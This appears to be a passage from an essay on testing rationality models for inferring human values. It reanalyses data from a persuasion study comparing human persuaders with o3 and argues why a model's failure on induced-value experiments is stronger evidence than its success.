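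Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, use a similar idea to measure, without knowing people's preferences, how well they make financial decisions. They compare how much a person values the same opportunity under two descriptions, one easier to understand than the other. For example, a $100 deposit earning 7% compound interest grows to about $197 in ten years. Suppose a woman values a promise of $197 in ten years at $120 today, but values the deposit at only $100. Her patience should affect both valuations equally, so the $20 difference is a mistake.

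They used this measure to compare two kinds of financial education, one with practice and feedback and one without. The two did equally well on the usual measures, such as scores on a financial literacy test, but only the version with practice reduced people's average bias. Bernheim (2015) suggests that the usual measures can mislead because a lesson may change people's behaviour only because the teacher exhorts them or because they defer to the teacher. They may then act against the preferences they would have if they understood their options.

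An IRL researcher could apply the same test to a rationality model. If the model infers different values from two descriptions of the same thing, it fails, and the researcher can see this without knowing the true value. But a model that passes could still be wrong, because an arbitrary number might have influenced both answers in the same way. The researcher also has to decide which descriptions are equivalent, which is easy for compound interest but not for mugs. Kahneman and colleagues regard the $4 difference between sellers' and choosers' prices as a genuine preference, so treating selling and choosing as equivalent would be a normative assumption.

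### A persuasion game with both kinds of value

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same game with assigned values and with people's own values. The study was designed to compare human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, but its data also offer a rare chance to see how well a simple rationality model does with each kind of value.

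In each game, a participant called the target chooses among three policy proposals. Each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things, such as a school's budget, its students' choice of meals and animal welfare. The target sees only some of these effects. A persuader who sees all of them then tries to persuade her to choose a particular proposal.

In one experiment, the researchers told targets what to like and dislike, and paid them $1 for each game in which they chose the best proposal by those values. In another, targets first said in a survey whether they would prefer each thing to increase or decrease, and the researchers turned each answer into a value of +1, 0 or −1.

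Before any messages, each target said which proposal she would choose. This is a forward test of a very simple model, in which people add up the effects they know about and pick the proposal with the highest total. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's initial choice did not match the model. With assigned values, they excluded 182 completed games and kept 184. With survey values, they excluded 224 and kept 146. Because the model also failed often with assigned values, the high exclusion rate with survey values is weaker evidence against carry-over than it would be alone.

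| Persuader in the game | Mismatches, assigned values | Mismatches, survey values |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 93 of 199 (47%) | 99 of 204 (49%) |
| o3 | 89 of 167 (53%) | 125 of 166 (75%) |
| All | 182 of 366 (50%) | 224 of 370 (61%) |

Someone who chose at random between three proposals would disagree with the model 67% of the time. Targets with assigned values disagreed with it in half the games, although the task involved only a little addition. So most of the 61% disagreement rate for survey values can't be explained by the values being people's own.

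The remaining difference of 11 percentage points comes almost entirely from the games with o3. But o3 can't have caused it, because targets made their first choice before receiving any messages and didn't know whether they would face a person or a machine. If people's own values were generally harder to model, the difference should also appear in the games with human persuaders, where it was only two points. The groups may have contained different sorts of people, and since each participant could play up to five games, a few careless ones could have affected the totals. The number of people involved is unclear, because Moore and colleagues report 422 games but 79 participants, who could have played at most 395.

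The survey may also have produced mismatches by measuring people's values badly. Suppose a woman wants animal welfare to increase a lot, and the school's budget and the choice of meals to increase slightly. The researchers score all three as +1. If one proposal improves animal welfare and another improves the other two, the model predicts that she will choose the second, by 2 points to 1. But if she cares three times as much about animal welfare as about either of the others, she should choose the first. The researchers would then exclude her game even though her choice followed from her values.

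Some targets also played games that didn't suit their survey answers. The researchers looked for a game designed for someone with the target's values, and used the first one available if there was none. They mention that this could happen when someone gave too many neutral answers. A target who is neutral about everything has no best proposal, so a mismatch wouldn't help explain how she chooses.

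Assigned values also had problems, which may have made the two figures look more alike. One computer-controlled target in an earlier experiment was assigned a dislike of student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. If human targets received roles like this, their own values may have interfered with their choices. The $1 bonus also seems to have depended on the final choice, so targets may have had no financial reason to be careful with the first one.

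A fairer comparison would give each set of survey values to a second participant as an assigned role in the same game. Both people would face the same addition, so any difference in mismatches would be easier to attribute to whether the values were the participant's own. Measuring how much people care about each thing, not just whether they want more or less of it, would improve the comparison further.

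Excluding the mismatches also affects what we can conclude about persuasion from the study. The 146 remaining games are the ones in which the simple model predicted the target's first choice. In these games, o3 succeeded 43% of the time when it could not see the target's survey answers and 94% of the time when it could. The difference is statistically significant with the exclusions but not without them. Any study that infers people's values and then drops the people who don't fit runs the risk that its results depend on who was dropped.

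Moore and colleagues also suggest that persuaders changed what targets valued, which would be a serious problem for a model with a fixed reward. With survey values, human persuaders succeeded in 45% of games, but the same information would have persuaded a perfectly rational target in only 4%. This gap of 41 percentage points was 34 points when the values were assigned. For o3, the gap was 54 points with survey values and 49 with assigned values. Since assigned values were not supposed to change, most of the gap probably has another cause. For example, when two proposals were equally good, human targets sometimes switched to the persuader's proposal, whereas the rational target always kept its first choice.

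### Why failure counts for more than success

Acting on one's own values takes every step that trading a token with an assigned value does, and it also requires forming a value and perhaps weighing it against others. If a model can't describe how people act on an assigned value, it is unlikely to do better when they have to form the value themselves. A model that succeeds with tokens may still describe one of the extra steps incorrectly.

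For example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model works when people act on their own values. If it does, she expects it to pass a test with induced values 90% of the time. If it doesn't, she thinks it will still pass 60% of the time, because the test leaves out the steps most likely to cause trouble. A pass should then raise her confidence from 50% to 60%, while a failure should lower it to 20%. These numbers are illustrative. If she thought choices under induced values had nothing in common with choices based on people's own values, neither result should change her confidence.

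A model's failure is weaker evidence against it when the laboratory caused the failure. Students who misread an unfamiliar selling procedure, or who have less than a cent to lose by answering carelessly, may make mistakes they would not make in a familiar shop with their own money. A researcher can test for this by raising the stakes, giving people practice or changing the procedure. If the model still fails, she has good reason not to apply it to people's own values.

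A model's success is stronger evidence that it can infer people's own values when the experiment includes more of the steps those values involve. Recovering the values assigned to tokens tests only whether the model captures how people act on a number they were given. The test is much harder if the model must also recover values that people had to discover by trial and error, and infer the same value for a noise whatever price people heard first. Even a model that passes could be wrong about how much someone dislikes the noise, and there is no assigned value to check its estimate against.
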